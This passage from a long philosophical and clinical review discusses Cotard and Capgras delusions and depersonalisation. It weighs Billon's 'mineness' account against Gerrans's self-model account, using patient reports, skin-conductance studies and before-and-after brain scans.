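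This explains why patients doubt the people closest to them, but not why they doubt only one of those people, or only in some circumstances. The man Nuara and colleagues tested rejected his son but accepted his daughter. DS accepted his father on the telephone, and it is hard to believe that his whole relation to the world changed during each call.

A general loss of feeling is also not enough to produce the delusion, even when it extends to a spouse. Billon quotes a woman with depersonalisation who said that kissing her husband was "like kissing a table" and that neither he nor her child gave her any thrill. By her own account she had lost the warmth that Capgras patients are supposed to lack, but she still called him her husband.

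Ratcliffe distinguishes existential feelings from emotions partly on the grounds that existential feelings are not about anyone or anything in particular. He would give up this distinction if he said that existential feeling could change towards one person only. It seems better to keep his suggestion that feeling helps to make up our sense of who someone is, and to drop the requirement that the whole world seem changed.

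Billon (2024) thinks that patients such as Ball's perceive all the usual properties of things and still miss something about the things themselves. Billon takes this as evidence against many philosophers' assumption that experience can only tell a man what his wife is like, so his experience would be exactly the same if a perfect double replaced her. A Capgras patient might likewise perceive everything about his wife except that it is her. General derealisation could make such an experience more likely without determining whom it affects.

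Researchers could test how general the change is by asking Capgras patients about the people they still accept. If Ratcliffe is right about these patients, a man who takes his son for an impostor but still accepts his daughter should find her a little unfamiliar or unreal too.

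## Cotard syndrome as experience that no longer seems one's own

Depersonalisation is much more common than Cotard syndrome and, according to Billon's *What Is It Like to Lack Mineness?*, affects around 2% of the population. People with depersonalisation say it is as if their bodies were not theirs, as if they had no thoughts, or even as if they did not exist. Cotard patients make the same claims without the "as if". Billon concludes that the two groups have similar experiences, but that Cotard patients believe what only seems true to depersonalised people. Cotard and Janet had already suspected a connection. Billon adds an account of what is missing from these experiences and how its loss could lead patients to deny that their bodies are theirs, that they have thoughts or that they exist.

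### The same complaints with "as if"

Billon's papers contain dozens of remarks from both groups. These are typical:

| Subject | Cotard patients | People with depersonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Body | "I have no stomach, I never feel hungry" | "Parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me" |
| Emotions | Some deny having any feelings | "I can feel numb of feelings, almost empty inside" |
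| Thoughts | "I don't have a mind" | "I have the feeling of not having any thoughts at all" |
| Life | Many say that they are dead | "I don't feel alive in any way whatsoever" |
| Existence | "I am not anything anymore. I do not exist" | "It seemed to me that I did not exist anymore at all" |
| The world | Some deny that their city or the whole world exists | "It was like a dream as if I was outside of the world" |
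| Time | Some deny that time exists or passes | "Yesterday, today, tomorrow seem to me like the same thing" |

Billon calls the match between what Cotard patients and people with depersonalisation say about themselves almost perfect. The match looks closer because he could choose his examples from well over a century of case reports. But the sentence about the body comes from the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, the standard questionnaire for depersonalisation, so it is presumably a common complaint and not just one patient's wording.

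### Mine, now and actual

When we look at a white sheet of paper, there is something it is like to see it. The seeing also seems to be ours, and we don't have to work out who is doing it. Billon calls this second feature subjective character, or mineness. The idea is as old as the study of depersonalisation. Ludovic Dugas, the French philosopher who introduced the term "depersonalisation" in 1898, used "personalisation" for whatever makes a thought or a pain seem to be one's own.

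Billon thinks that experiences normally also have a "present character", meaning that they seem to be happening now, and an "actual character", meaning that they seem to be happening in the actual world and not in a merely possible or imaginary one. Healthy people hardly notice these three features because their experiences always have them, which leaves nothing to compare them with. This would explain why patients find it so hard to say what they have lost.

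Suppose a man's bodily sensations stop seeming to be his. He still feels an ache in a hand, but because the ache doesn't seem to be his, the hand may not either. If the intentions behind his movements stop seeming to be his, he may feel like a puppet. If his emotions and thoughts do, they may seem to be someone else's, or he may feel that he has none. And if nothing he experiences seems to be his, he may feel mentally dead. Patients in this state often compare themselves to robots or zombies, and Billon thinks many who say they feel dead mean that they feel mentally dead in this way.

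One might object that a patient who notices a pain has no reason to deny having one, even if it doesn't seem to be his. Billon can reply that saying "I have a pain" means saying that the pain is one's own, which no longer seems true to the patient.

Another possibility is that patients have lost only the sense of doing things. Some philosophers explain thought insertion this way, a symptom mainly of schizophrenia in which people say that thoughts in their minds are not their own. Billon replies that depersonalised people also disown pains that someone else causes. One of Janet's patients said, when he pinched her, that it hurt and that her arm felt like withdrawing, but that it was "a pain that did not reach the soul". People don't normally feel that they are producing a pain someone else causes, so the absence of that feeling can't be what made hers seem strange. This makes it hard to reduce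 mineness to a sense of control.

Billon explains denials of time by appealing to present character, the sense that an experience is happening now. If no experience seems to have it, a person may stop grasping the difference between past, present and future. Claudine, another patient of Janet's, explained that she said "25 years ago" because everything seemed equally distant in time. Billon also cites a study of 204 people with depersonalisation, about 70% of whom complained that what had only just happened seemed long past.

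He explains denials of the world mainly by a loss of actual character. If a woman's experiences no longer seem to belong to the actual world, the streets and people she sees will seem unreal too. In 2016 he thought that a loss of present character could add to this, because we tend to treat what is happening now as more real than the past or the future.

By 2022 Billon had changed this part of his account. He argued against the idea that our sense of reality is a sense of the present, because people can find the world unreal without any disturbance in their sense of time, and because we normally take our memories to be of real events. He suggested instead that we are dimly aware of an underlying substance in things, and that in derealisation the world seems to lack it, as a perfect computer simulation might. He called this idea extremely speculative, but his account of the most common denials,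 which concern the patient rather than the world, does not depend on it.

Knappik (2022) criticises accounts that trace depersonalisation to a change in some global feature of consciousness such as mineness. On Billon's account, mineness can fade by degrees, and from some experiences but not others. The account can therefore cover both a patient who disowns only her hands and one who denies existing, but it would also fit almost any other pattern of complaints, which is a reason for caution.

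Billon mentions a sign of lost mineness that would give us evidence beyond the complaints themselves. Depersonalised people remember their past as accurately as anyone, but in their memories they often see themselves from outside, as a bystander would have. Billon thinks we need mineness to remember and imagine things from our own point of view. If he is right, Cotard patients should have the same kind of memories, and a doctor could check this by asking them.

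### Patients who stop saying "I"

The hardest denial to explain is "I do not exist". Billon thinks that patients who say this know that something is walking and talking, but doubt that it is an "I", something entitled to speak of itself in the first person. The young woman in Mexico City gave this kind of reason when she said she could not feel herself. Billon argues that this reading also removes the apparent contradiction in denying one's own existence.

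In *Basic Self-Awareness*, Billon supports the idea with the ways patients refer to themselves. One depersonalised patient used to say "we", because his thoughts seemed to be those of "a public body or corporation". Another compared her life to a film and asked, "Who is watching the film?"

Cotard patients go further. One called herself "Madam zero". A nineteenth-century patient, père Lambert, said that père Lambert was no longer there and that this was a machine made to resemble him. A woman known as Catherine X always called herself "the person of myself". When the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski asked a patient who he was, he answered, "This is not a man", and added that it could imitate a signature. JK, whom Leafhead examined, did say "I", but only to refer to a voice: "I am just a voice and if that goes I won't be anything."

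A Cotard patient might avoid "I" because she already believes that she does not exist, so this way of talking could be a result of the delusion. Depersonalised patients are more useful because they have no such belief, but Billon admits that they only occasionally give up "I". The examples still count against the view that patients who deny existing mean only that they have no emotions, because someone who had merely stopped feeling love or fear would have no reason to call himself "this".

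### Pictures, faces and heartbeats

Since depersonalised people often say that they feel no emotion, researchers have tested whether their bodies respond to emotional stimuli. In one experiment, they measured skin conductance in 15 patients with depersonalisation, 15 healthy people and 11 people with anxiety disorders. The participants heard an unexpected clap, took a deep sigh, and looked at five unpleasant, five pleasant and five neutral pictures. The depersonalised patients responded significantly less than usual to the unpleasant pictures.

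*Autonomic response in the perception of disgust and happiness in depersonalization disorder* reports a later test with happy and disgusted faces. The 16 patients with depersonalisation had smaller skin conductance responses than 15 people with anxiety disorders. The comparison with 15 healthy participants matters more, because anxious people may respond more strongly than average.

Brain scans suggest a similar reduction. *Depersonalization disorder* describes a study in which six depersonalised patients, ten people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and six healthy volunteers looked at unpleasant and neutral scenes. The depersonalised patients found the unpleasant scenes much less emotive than the other two groups did. These scenes also produced a weaker response in their insula, a brain region that represents the state of the body and contributes to feelings such as disgust. Oddly, only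 the neutral scenes activated the insula in these patients, but this may be due to chance because there were only six of them.

In the patients, the unpleasant scenes activated part of the right prefrontal cortex instead. *Limbic and prefrontal responses to facial emotion expressions in depersonalization* reports a similar pattern for happy and sad faces. Activity in the patients' limbic system fell as the expressions became more intense, while emotional faces increased activity in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex. Both results fit the idea that the frontal lobes suppress emotion in depersonalisation, though neither shows that the frontal activity caused the reduction.

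People with depersonalisation seem to sense and control their bodies normally, although they often complain that their bodies feel foreign. In 1965 Cappon and Banks compared 20 depersonalised patients with matched healthy people and found no difference on objective measures of bodily perception and control. In 2014 Michal and colleagues found that people with depersonalisation were as good as others at detecting their own heartbeats.

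Billon's account predicts normal heartbeat detection, because the patient still feels her heartbeat and can report it correctly, even though the sensation doesn't seem to be hers. Normal detection is much harder to explain if depersonalised people simply sense their bodies less well.

The evidence is mixed, however. Billon points to 2016 results by Schulz and colleagues as a sign that patients may have subtler abnormalities in sensing the body or processing emotion. He also notes that the abnormalities in emotional processing have been slight and have varied between studies, citing another paper by Michal and colleagues (2013).

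### Whether mineness is a kind of emotion

If depersonalised people respond less to unpleasant things, mineness might be an emotion or closely related to one. Billon's account would then be a more detailed version of the emotion theories. In 2016 Billon doubted this but left the question open, though he argued that losing mineness would weaken emotion. To be afraid is to feel that one is in danger oneself. If a woman's fear no longer seemed to be hers, she wouldn't feel that she was in danger, and the state would hardly seem like fear to her.

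On this view, emotional numbness is a result of what has gone wrong, not its cause. That would make sense of Leafhead's patient MB, who looked anxious but said she had lost all feeling. She may have been anxious in a way that no longer seemed hers. The view fits RB less well. He was frantic about the ward clock and thought he was dead. If he felt his own fear, at least some of his experience must still have seemed his own.

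Billon later argued against the idea that mineness depends on emotion. The observable emotional reactions of depersonalised patients seem normal. Dugas at first thought that losing the sense of self was a loss of emotion, but he had abandoned this theory by 1911, partly because his patients reacted normally. The psychiatrist Paul Schilder also saw natural emotional reactions in patients who said they had no feelings. If mineness depended on a normal capacity for emotion, these patients should still have felt that their experiences were their own.

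What depersonalised patients feel, as opposed to what others observe, is clearly abnormal, but Billon thinks this is because it lacks mineness. One of Dugas's patients said, "I only feel anger from the outside, by its physiological reactions." If his anger is abnormal because it doesn't seem to be his, it would be circular to use it to explain why his experiences in general don't seem to be his.

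The first half of this argument relies heavily on what clinicians could see. A patient can smile, frown and flinch at the right moments and still sweat less than other people when shown an unpleasant picture, a difference no doctor would notice in a consultation. Billon accepts that depersonalised people probably have some emotional disorder, but he replies that any theory would predict one, because a dog that seems unreal is less frightening than one that seems real.

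That is fair, but it means that the skin conductance results and the scans can't show whether the loss of emotion or the loss of mineness comes first. Gerrans has since argued that mineness does depend on affect, and Billon concedes that Gerrans's version avoids these objections.

### How much the shared words show

Billon's comparison assumes that people who say similar things have similar experiences. Depersonalised people struggle to describe their experiences, and *Bodily Feeling in Depersonalisation* notes that patients often complain that this difficulty adds to the unpleasantness. People who struggle to find words may use the same few phrases for different experiences. "As if I were dead" is an obvious way to describe feeling numb, exhausted or hopeless.

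The "as if" is also ambiguous, as Billon acknowledges. It can mean that something really seems so, although the patient knows it isn't, or it can merely introduce a comparison. The woman whom Janet pinched said that her skin was "miles away" from her brain, but her arm presumably did not feel miles long.

Whether Billon's theory is complete depends on which of these meanings patients usually intend. A Cotard patient can take his experience at face value only if he already seems to himself to be dead or absent. If depersonalised people are only making a comparison, and Cotard patients have the same experience, then Cotard patients must get the idea that they are dead from somewhere else. The theory would then need an extra step, similar to the one Leafhead found missing from her own.

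The older case reports are doubtful evidence because their authors often did not separate the two groups. Billon attributes the remark about the pain that did not reach the soul to a delusional patient, but elsewhere he uses it to illustrate depersonalisation, in a chapter where he restricts that term to people who are not deluded. Since it is unclear which group the speaker belonged to, the remark can't show that the two groups resemble each other. The questionnaire and the more recent reports are better evidence.

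There may also be real differences between Cotard patients and depersonalised people. Mademoiselle X and many of Cotard's other patients were numb to pain, whereas depersonalised people usually have no measurable loss of sensation. Billon replies that clinicians in the early twentieth century found no particular sensory loss in Cotard patients either, so Mademoiselle X's numbness may have been a separate symptom. The comparison also leaves out the belief in immortality, which more than half of Berrios and Luque's patients held. This belief has no obvious counterpart in depersonalisation.

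The most persuasive evidence that Cotard syndrome and depersonalisation share an experience is that Cotard patients often go through periods of depersonalisation without delusions, as the musician in Mexico City did for years. A patient who has had both could say whether the experience changed when the delusion began. That report would be better evidence than any comparison of different people's descriptions, although someone recovering from a delusion may not remember it well.

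### Why most depersonalised people are not deluded

If people with depersonalisation have the same kind of experience as Cotard patients, we still need to explain why so few of them come to believe that they are dead or do not exist. Billon suggests that Cotard patients may have a reasoning bias that makes them accept things as they seem. Alternatively, a wider range of their experiences may have lost mineness, and to a greater degree, which would make the appearance harder to resist. He prefers the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because few studies have tested how Cotard patients reason.

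Depersonalised people reason normally, as far as anyone has been able to measure. They also work hard to resist their own impressions. One told his doctor that he often had to go into a shop and ask for something, to get "a new proof" that he was really himself.

Some of them seem to have lost the sense that their experiences are their own as completely as anyone could. One described a lasting change after which there was "literally no more experience of a 'me' at all". If that is accurate, it is hard to see what further loss would have made this person deluded, so the bias looks like the better explanation. But people exaggerate, and someone who can describe the change so clearly may have kept more of that sense than he thinks.

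In Billon's theory, the experience is about the patient from the start and he only has to fail to reject it, so the bias would not have to be the self-blame that Young and Leafhead proposed. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the cases of D.R., who tended to blame outside causes, and the woman with schizophrenia who was not depressed.

It also barely describes the bias. The two groups are not always clearly distinct, either. In 1873 the doctor Maurice Krishaber described a patient who said that he had doubted his own existence, and "at times even disbelieved in it".

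## Cotard syndrome as a failure of the brain's model of its body

Philip Gerrans once traced Cotard syndrome to the loss of feeling in extreme depression, but he now uses a loss of feeling to explain only depersonalisation. In *A vessel without a pilot*, Gerrans (2022) argues that Cotard patients have lost something much larger, the self-model, which is the brain's representation of the organism as a single lasting self. If Gerrans is right, then, contrary to Billon, the mineness that depersonalised people lose is a kind of felt emotion, and Cotard patients have suffered a different breakdown from depersonalised people.

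### Regulating the body by prediction

A living body has to keep its temperature, energy supply and much else within narrow limits. According to the theory Gerrans adopts, the brain does this by predicting the body's internal state and comparing the prediction with signals from interoception, the sensing of that state. The brain treats any mismatch as an error, which it can reduce by revising the prediction or by acting to make the body match it.

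Gerrans uses tiredness as an example. A tired woman can't sense or directly change the adenosine in her brain or the glycogen in her muscles. She feels tiredness, a single summary of many processes. She can manage that feeling by sleeping or drinking coffee, and in doing so she roughly manages the underlying processes.

A person repeatedly feels tiredness, hunger, thirst and pain, and can usually change these feelings by acting. According to Gerrans, the brain attributes them all to one lasting thing that its actions can affect. Each time she rests and feels refreshed, or eats and feels full, the result confirms this assumption. Gerrans compares the self-model to the aeroplane symbol on a pilot's screen. The pilot banks the plane by moving the symbol, without direct contact with the systems that keep the plane in the air. The symbol is useful because it is much simpler than those systems.

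Some bodily signals also become felt emotions. A woman's heart may race equally fast during exercise and panic, but one feels like exertion and the other like dread. Gerrans thinks the difference lies in how the brain interprets the racing heart. The brain constantly assesses how she is doing relative to her goals and whether she can cope, and during panic it interprets the heartbeat as part of a threat she can't handle. He calls this interpretation affective transcription. It depends heavily on the insula, whose back part mainly registers the state of the body, while the front part links that information to emotion. The highest level of the self-model is the "I" in the stories people tell about their lives.

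### How the self-model fails

Gerrans thinks that only the emotional level fails in depersonalisation. He follows the psychiatrist Mauricio Sierra, who argued that the frontal lobes suppress the front of the insula to protect a person from overwhelming anxiety. The person's heart still races and she can still detect the beats, but the racing no longer produces fear. Because her brain predicted an emotion that doesn't come, the world seems strange and she feels detached from her own experience.

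Gerrans asks why she should feel detached and not merely flat, and answers that felt emotions are part of the brain's evidence that there is a self to have them. This is plausible for fear, which presents a danger as a danger to oneself. But a depressed person can complain of feeling nothing without adding that her hands don't seem to be hers. Depersonalised people do say such things about their bodies, which is odd if the bodily level of the self-model is intact. Gerrans can reply that we rarely sense the body without some emotion, so losing the emotion also changes how the body feels. This is reasonable, but it makes the two levels less separate than his theory suggests.

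The neuroscientist Anil Seth, on whose work Gerrans draws, has a related account. In 2012, he and his colleagues proposed that the feeling of presence, the sense that oneself and the world are really there, arises when the brain successfully predicts the body's internal signals. They suggested that these predictions become too imprecise in depersonalisation. Gerrans instead emphasises the missing step from bodily signal to emotion.

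Gerrans thinks the damage in Cotard syndrome usually starts at the lowest level, with what Stephan and colleagues called dyshomeostasis, a lasting failure to regulate the body's basic functions. They used the idea to explain depression. Suppose a woman is exhausted, and neither sleep nor anything else she tries helps. Eventually she concludes that nothing she does makes any difference, and she may come to think the same about the rest of her life.

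Gerrans extends this to patients whose sleep, appetite, arousal and movement go wrong. Errors that the brain can't reduce overwhelm one level of the self-model after another, until the brain stops treating the body as something it can control. On this theory, the sense of self depends on that control, so patients lose both. They can still say "I", but no bodily or emotional experience supports the word. Gerrans thinks this is why JK, one of Leafhead's patients, called herself just a voice.

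This account applies to both severe depression and encephalitis, which otherwise have little in common, and it can explain why many patients deny having a stomach, a heart or blood. It also avoids the awkward inference from "I feel nothing" to "I must be dead". On this account, the patient is reporting the loss of a self because her brain no longer represents it.

However, it seems to predict far too many Cotard patients. Gerrans lists cancer, chemotherapy and autoimmune disease among the causes of severe dyshomeostasis, but few people with these illnesses say that they do not exist. He also treats anti-NMDAR encephalitis as a clear example of regulation failing at every level. In this illness, antibodies attack a receptor that nerve cells throughout the brain use to communicate. Patients can develop hallucinations, seizures, clouded consciousness, catatonia (severe disturbances of movement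 and speech) and unstable control of the heart and blood pressure. Yet *Cotard syndrome in anti-NMDAR encephalitis* (Ramirez Bermúdez, Bustamante-Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reports that of 85 patients seen over six years in Mexico City, only nine had nihilistic delusions (beliefs that they were dead, or that parts of them were missing or ruined), and only two of the nine held them steadily.

Some of the other 76 may have been too ill to tell anyone what they believed. Even so, it seems a person can lose much of the control Gerrans describes without denying that she is alive. He could say that the breakdown has to pass some threshold, but he gives no way of measuring it.

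Patients' complaints don't fit the account perfectly either. If chaotic signals overwhelm the self-model, we might expect patients to complain of turmoil in their bodies. Many instead complain that their bodies have gone quiet, saying that they never feel hungry or that their blood has stopped. RB's terror at the ward clock is also hard to explain if the emotional level has collapsed along with the rest, because the clock plainly mattered to him.

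### Whether mineness is a kind of emotion

Billon treats mineness as a feature of all experience, so anger can lose it just as a sight or a sound can. One of his main arguments that mineness does not depend on emotion was that depersonalised people show normal emotional reactions.

Gerrans replies that the brain can separate the components of an emotion, which include changes in the body, an urge to act, a facial expression, a shift of attention and the feeling itself. A bomb disposal expert, for example, knows that she is in danger but suppresses the urge to run. A depersonalised man might likewise frown, flush and raise his voice without feeling angry. Billon quotes Schilder on patients' natural reactions, but Gerrans points out that Schilder goes on to say that the patients' emotions are greatly altered. They complain that "love and hate have perished with them".

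This is a good answer to the argument from behaviour, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Gerrans and Billon can both explain Dugas's patient, who felt his anger only "from the outside". Gerrans would say that the man had the bodily reactions without the feeling, and Billon would say that he had the feeling but it didn't seem to be his. It's also unclear whether depersonalised people lose only the feeling, since their skin conductance responses to unpleasant pictures are weaker than normal.

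Gerrans's account of pain asymbolia supports Billon's view. People with this condition can detect pain but don't find it distressing, and the philosopher Colin Klein has called it "depersonalisation for pain". According to Gerrans, the pain signal arrives but doesn't cause distress because it does not become part of the self-model. The patient therefore lacks distress because he doesn't experience the pain as his own. Billon proposes the same order for emotions in general.

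Gerrans also cites evidence that the front of the insula becomes more active again as depersonalised patients recover, and that their emotional numbness and other symptoms improve together. This fits his view that the return of emotion restores mineness, but it also fits Billon's view that emotions feel normal again once they seem to be one's own. A patient whose emotions came back while her thoughts and sensations still seemed not to be hers would be good evidence for Billon.

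### Patient R

If the insula is essential to the sense of self, losing it should severely impair that sense. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports tests of a man called R, whose encephalitis in 1980 destroyed about 90% of his insula and almost all of his anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion and in monitoring one's own actions. He also lost both amygdalas, much of the inner part of the frontal lobes and most of his ability to form new memories, but his intelligence remained normal.

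R passed nearly every test of self-awareness. An experimenter pretended to wipe R's nose and smeared it with black eye shadow. Fifteen minutes later, when R would have forgotten this because of his poor memory, he looked in a mirror and wiped the make-up off. He picked himself out of every photograph he was in, though he recognised himself in only half of the same pictures when the researchers cropped them to show just his face. He was as good as healthy people at judging how much he controlled a moving box on a screen. When an interviewer asked whether he could doubt his own existence, he said no, because "you should always realize you are alive and existing".

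Gerrans answers that a person could pass these tests using knowledge and habit, without feeling any emotion. He points out that R doesn't get used to repeated painful stimuli and flinches as if startled each time, which he takes to mean that R detects pain but isn't distressed by it. However, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) concluded that R does feel the distress of pain. They suggested that the missing regions normally help control reactions to pain. Exaggerated reactions are therefore compatible with R suffering as much as anyone else, or more.

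Even if Gerrans is right about R's pain, R is a problem for his account of depersonalisation. On that account, a man who had lost the emotional level of his self-model should feel detached from his experience. But R told the interviewer that he had a sense of self, and described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory". Gerrans could say that R's brain had long since stopped predicting emotions, so their absence no longer seemed strange. However, people who looked after R reported informally that basic aspects of his self-awareness seemed intact within two weeks of the brain injury. R's own reports about what he has lost are not always reliable, since he insists that he can smell although he can't.

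R is less of a problem for Gerrans's account of Cotard syndrome. His brainstem and hypothalamus, which play a large part in regulating the body, are largely undamaged. He could also feel his heart pounding when researchers gave him a drug to speed it up, unless they also numbed his skin. His brain may therefore still be able to sense and control his body. But his case makes it hard to argue that Cotard patients deny existing simply because their insula is underactive.

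### The man whose brain had died

*Brain dead yet mind alive* (Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2013) describes a 48-year-old man who tried to electrocute himself while depressed. Eight months later he told his doctor that his brain was dead and that he no longer needed to eat or sleep. He accepted that he could see, hear, think and remember, and that his mind must therefore be alive. He had no explanation for a living mind in a body with a dead brain, yet he had no doubt about either claim.

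Journalists call him Graham. In IBTimes UK's *Dead Man Walking* he recalled, "I didn't even really have any thoughts. Everything was meaningless." This resembles the denials of thought that Billon describes. It also conflicts with what Graham told his doctor, unless he meant that he was thinking but his thoughts didn't seem real or didn't seem to be his.

The researchers used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure how much glucose different parts of his brain were using. According to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology website, the regions that used abnormally little included the precuneus and posterior cingulate, on the inner surface towards the back of the brain, and the inner and upper outer parts of the frontal lobes. Both posterior parietal lobes and the area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet also used less than normal. The thalamus, cerebellum and brainstem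 used more.

Steven Laureys, one of the neurologists who studied Graham, said that in 15 years of analysing PET scans he had never seen such a result in anyone who was on his feet. Activity in large parts of the frontal and parietal lobes was as low as in patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. Yet Graham could hold a conversation and had only moderate problems with attention and short-term memory when tested. Low activity in these regions therefore doesn't have the same consequences in everyone.

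Several of the underactive regions belong to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or remember their past. Gerrans places this network at the top of the self-model. The insula, which is central to his theory, is not among the regions Psyciencia lists. Gerrans allows that damage at any level of the self-model might make a person feel that he does not exist. His theory can therefore explain Graham's case, but it is also harder to test, since abnormal activity almost anywhere in the system would fit.

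### Mr A and two other patients with encephalitis

A better candidate for Gerrans's account is a 19-year-old man with autoimmune encephalitis, whose doctors called him Mr A. (He is not the 72-year-old Mr A who also had Capgras syndrome.) About a month before he entered hospital, he lost his appetite and almost stopped sleeping. He then said that his tendons had dried up and his organs were torn apart. Finally, he insisted that he had died and complained that he couldn't feel his blood moving any more. Gerrans would expect this order, in which basic functions fail first, complaints about the body follow, and the claim to be dead comes last.

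Restrepo-Martínez, Ramírez-Bermúdez and colleagues scanned Mr A's brain before and after electroconvulsive therapy and reported the results in 2019. Before treatment, activity in his insula and prefrontal cortex was markedly abnormal. Afterwards, he no longer believed he was dead, and the abnormalities had improved everywhere except the insula, which was still underactive. The researchers suggested that the insula had produced his strange experiences and the prefrontal cortex had failed to correct them.

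This explanation has a problem. Mr A was depersonalised when he came into hospital, but Edelstyn, Di Rosa and colleagues (2024) note in *Cotard's* that his depersonalisation disappeared along with the delusion. If low activity in the insula had caused it, it should have continued, because his insula was still underactive. He did go on believing that one of his kidneys wasn't working properly, so perhaps his insula still had some effect on how his body felt, though this belief was much less dramatic than his earlier delusion.

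Gerrans's long description of Mr A combines two people. The second half describes a patient of Ramirez Bermúdez and colleagues, a 37-year-old chiropractor who fell ill two days after the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, in which he had volunteered. He said that he was lying dead among the corpses in the rubble, and that the doctors and nurses were playing a game to hide this from him. "I do not have feelings because I am dead," he said. Leafhead's patients often reasoned the other way, giving their lack of feeling as evidence that they were dead.

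The other patient who held her belief steadily was a woman of 44. At first she was euphoric and overactive and hardly slept, and within days she was asking whether her family had been to her funeral. She wrote to tell them that she was dead, and advised her husband to remarry. She later became catatonic. After she recovered, she said that she had thought she was dead because time was passing so slowly and because she couldn't speak or move when she wanted to. This is close to what Gerrans means by losing control of the body. But that loss of control can't explain how the belief began, because she was still writing letters then.

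Ramirez Bermúdez and colleagues recorded no depersonalisation in either patient, but this may not count against Billon's account. If depersonalisation means feeling unreal while knowing that one isn't, a person who is convinced that she is dead can't have it. Billon's account requires only the same underlying experience, and it is not clear how the doctors would have detected this in someone who was deluded and sometimes mute.

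Both patients' scans showed low activity in the occipital lobes and the inner part of the parietal lobes. This pattern is typical of their kind of encephalitis, whether or not the patient has Cotard syndrome. The only unusual feature was that the right side was more affected than the left. Both patients were also catatonic when the researchers scanned them, and catatonia itself affects brain activity.

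### A physician's recollections

The most detailed account of what comes before the delusion is from D.R., a doctor with bipolar disorder. In her early fifties she went into hospital four times in a year with severe depression. She slept and ate poorly, lost weight and moved slowly. She also came to believe that her insides had dissolved, so that food dropped from her mouth into her hollow legs.

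Edelstyn and colleagues interviewed D.R. about four years later, when she was 55 and well. She remembered that, before the delusion, numbness had spread from her upper torso to her arms, head and legs. It turned into tingling in her toes, fingertips and face, especially around her eyes and down the sides of her nose. Her mouth felt too large, her legs felt wooden, and her head seemed miles above her body and unconnected to it.

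She felt tingling or distortion in places that have a rich nerve supply. Her account also resembles what people feel when part of the body goes numb for an ordinary reason. In a 2003 study of 36 people having limb or spinal anaesthetics for surgery, nearly half of those whose arm was numb felt as if their lips or mouth were swelling, although the anaesthetic hadn't reached those areas. The brain's maps of the hand and face lie side by side, so a loss of signals from one can affect how the other feels. When surgeons electrically stimulated the insula in patients with epilepsy, some patients felt tingling or numbness in the face, hands or legs.

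D.R.'s numbness began in her torso, which she later believed had dissolved. This is good evidence that a bodily change can supply the content of a Cotard delusion. But Gerrans's theory depends on a failure to control sleep or appetite, which is different from numbness of the skin, and D.R. had both. A head that seems unconnected to the body would also fit Billon's account. D.R. denied having insides but is not reported to have denied existing. Her memories may also be inaccurate after four years, particularly since, as a doctor, she would know how nerves and brain maps are arranged.

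A structural scan five years after the delusion began showed no abnormality in her insula. Such a scan can't show how active the region was during her illness, but the result means the delusion can occur without visible damage to the insula. LU, whose explanatory style McKay and Cipolotti tested, had signs of damage there on both sides, mostly on the right.

In remission, D.R.'s symptoms of depersonalisation were few and brief. She still often felt that her arms were long, her nose was big or her body was unusually heavy, and she had a dirty taste in her mouth. She also found it hard to recognise incomplete letters, objects in silhouette, and unfamiliar faces from new angles or in different light. Edelstyn and colleagues suggest that when her vision gave her poor information, distorted signals from inside her body may have had more influence, even when she looked in a mirror. This is speculation,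 because they tested her only after she recovered.

They write in their summary that in remission she tended to blame outside causes, which would be a problem for the theory that self-blame leads to Cotard syndrome. But in their results section, they report that she attributed bad events to internal causes over which she had little control. Until someone explains the discrepancy, her case shouldn't count for much against the theory.

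### Brain scans before and after recovery

Scanning a patient both during and after the delusion is more informative than a single scan because it can show which abnormalities go away with the belief. *Longitudinal Changes of Regional Cerebral Blood Flow* (Nomura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports such scans of a 52-year-old man with schizophrenia. He said he was dead, his heart had stopped, and his body was melting with swooshing sounds. Blood flow in his prefrontal cortex was higher than normal during the delusion and closer to normal after he recovered. The researchers found five earlier reports of blood flow before and after recovery. The table adds Mr A, whose scans measured glucose use, and the man with both syndromes whom Mouaffak and colleagues described.

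| Patient | Illness and treatment | During the delusion | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 56 | Depression; electroconvulsive therapy | Low in the frontal lobes, inner parietal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus | Improved |
| Woman, 57 | Depression; drugs | Low in both frontal lobes | Improved |
| Man, 27 | Schizophrenia-like illness; electroconvulsive therapy | Low in the left temporal, lower frontal and parietal lobes | Improved, except in the temporal lobe |
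| Man, 43 | Psychotic depression; drugs | No abnormality | No abnormality |
| Woman, 62 | Psychotic depression; drugs | Low in the parietal and occipital lobes | Much the same |
| Mr A, 19 | Encephalitis; electroconvulsive therapy | Abnormal in the prefrontal cortex, occipital lobe and insula | Improved, except in the insula |
| Man with both syndromes, 72 | Depression; drugs | Low in the prefrontal cortex; left front insula and anterior cingulate more active than after treatment | Prefrontal cortex still low; the other two less active |
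| Man, 52 | Schizophrenia; drugs | High in the prefrontal cortex; low in the occipital and parietal lobes, mainly on the right | Partly improved |

The prefrontal cortex was abnormal in most of these patients, but it was overactive in one and stayed underactive in another after he got better. The results for the insula also conflict. Mr A's insula was underactive both during and after his delusion, while the front of the 72-year-old man's left insula was more active during his illness than afterwards. Two patients recovered without any clear change in blood flow. *Cotard's Delusion From Subacute Encephalopathy With Seizures in Alcoholism* reports that low activity appeared in a 69-year-old man's right parietal lobe while his symptoms were mostly clearing up.

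Even a consistent change would be hard to interpret, because most of these patients also became less depressed as they recovered. Su, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Cerebral metabolism in major depressive disorder*, note that PET studies of depressed people have reported low activity in the prefrontal cortex and insula, though not always. *A case of recurrent depressive disorder presenting with Alice in Wonderland syndrome* cites many studies in which frontal activity fell during depression and partly recovered with treatment. So the improvements in the frontal lobes may have been unrelated to these patients' belief that they were dead.

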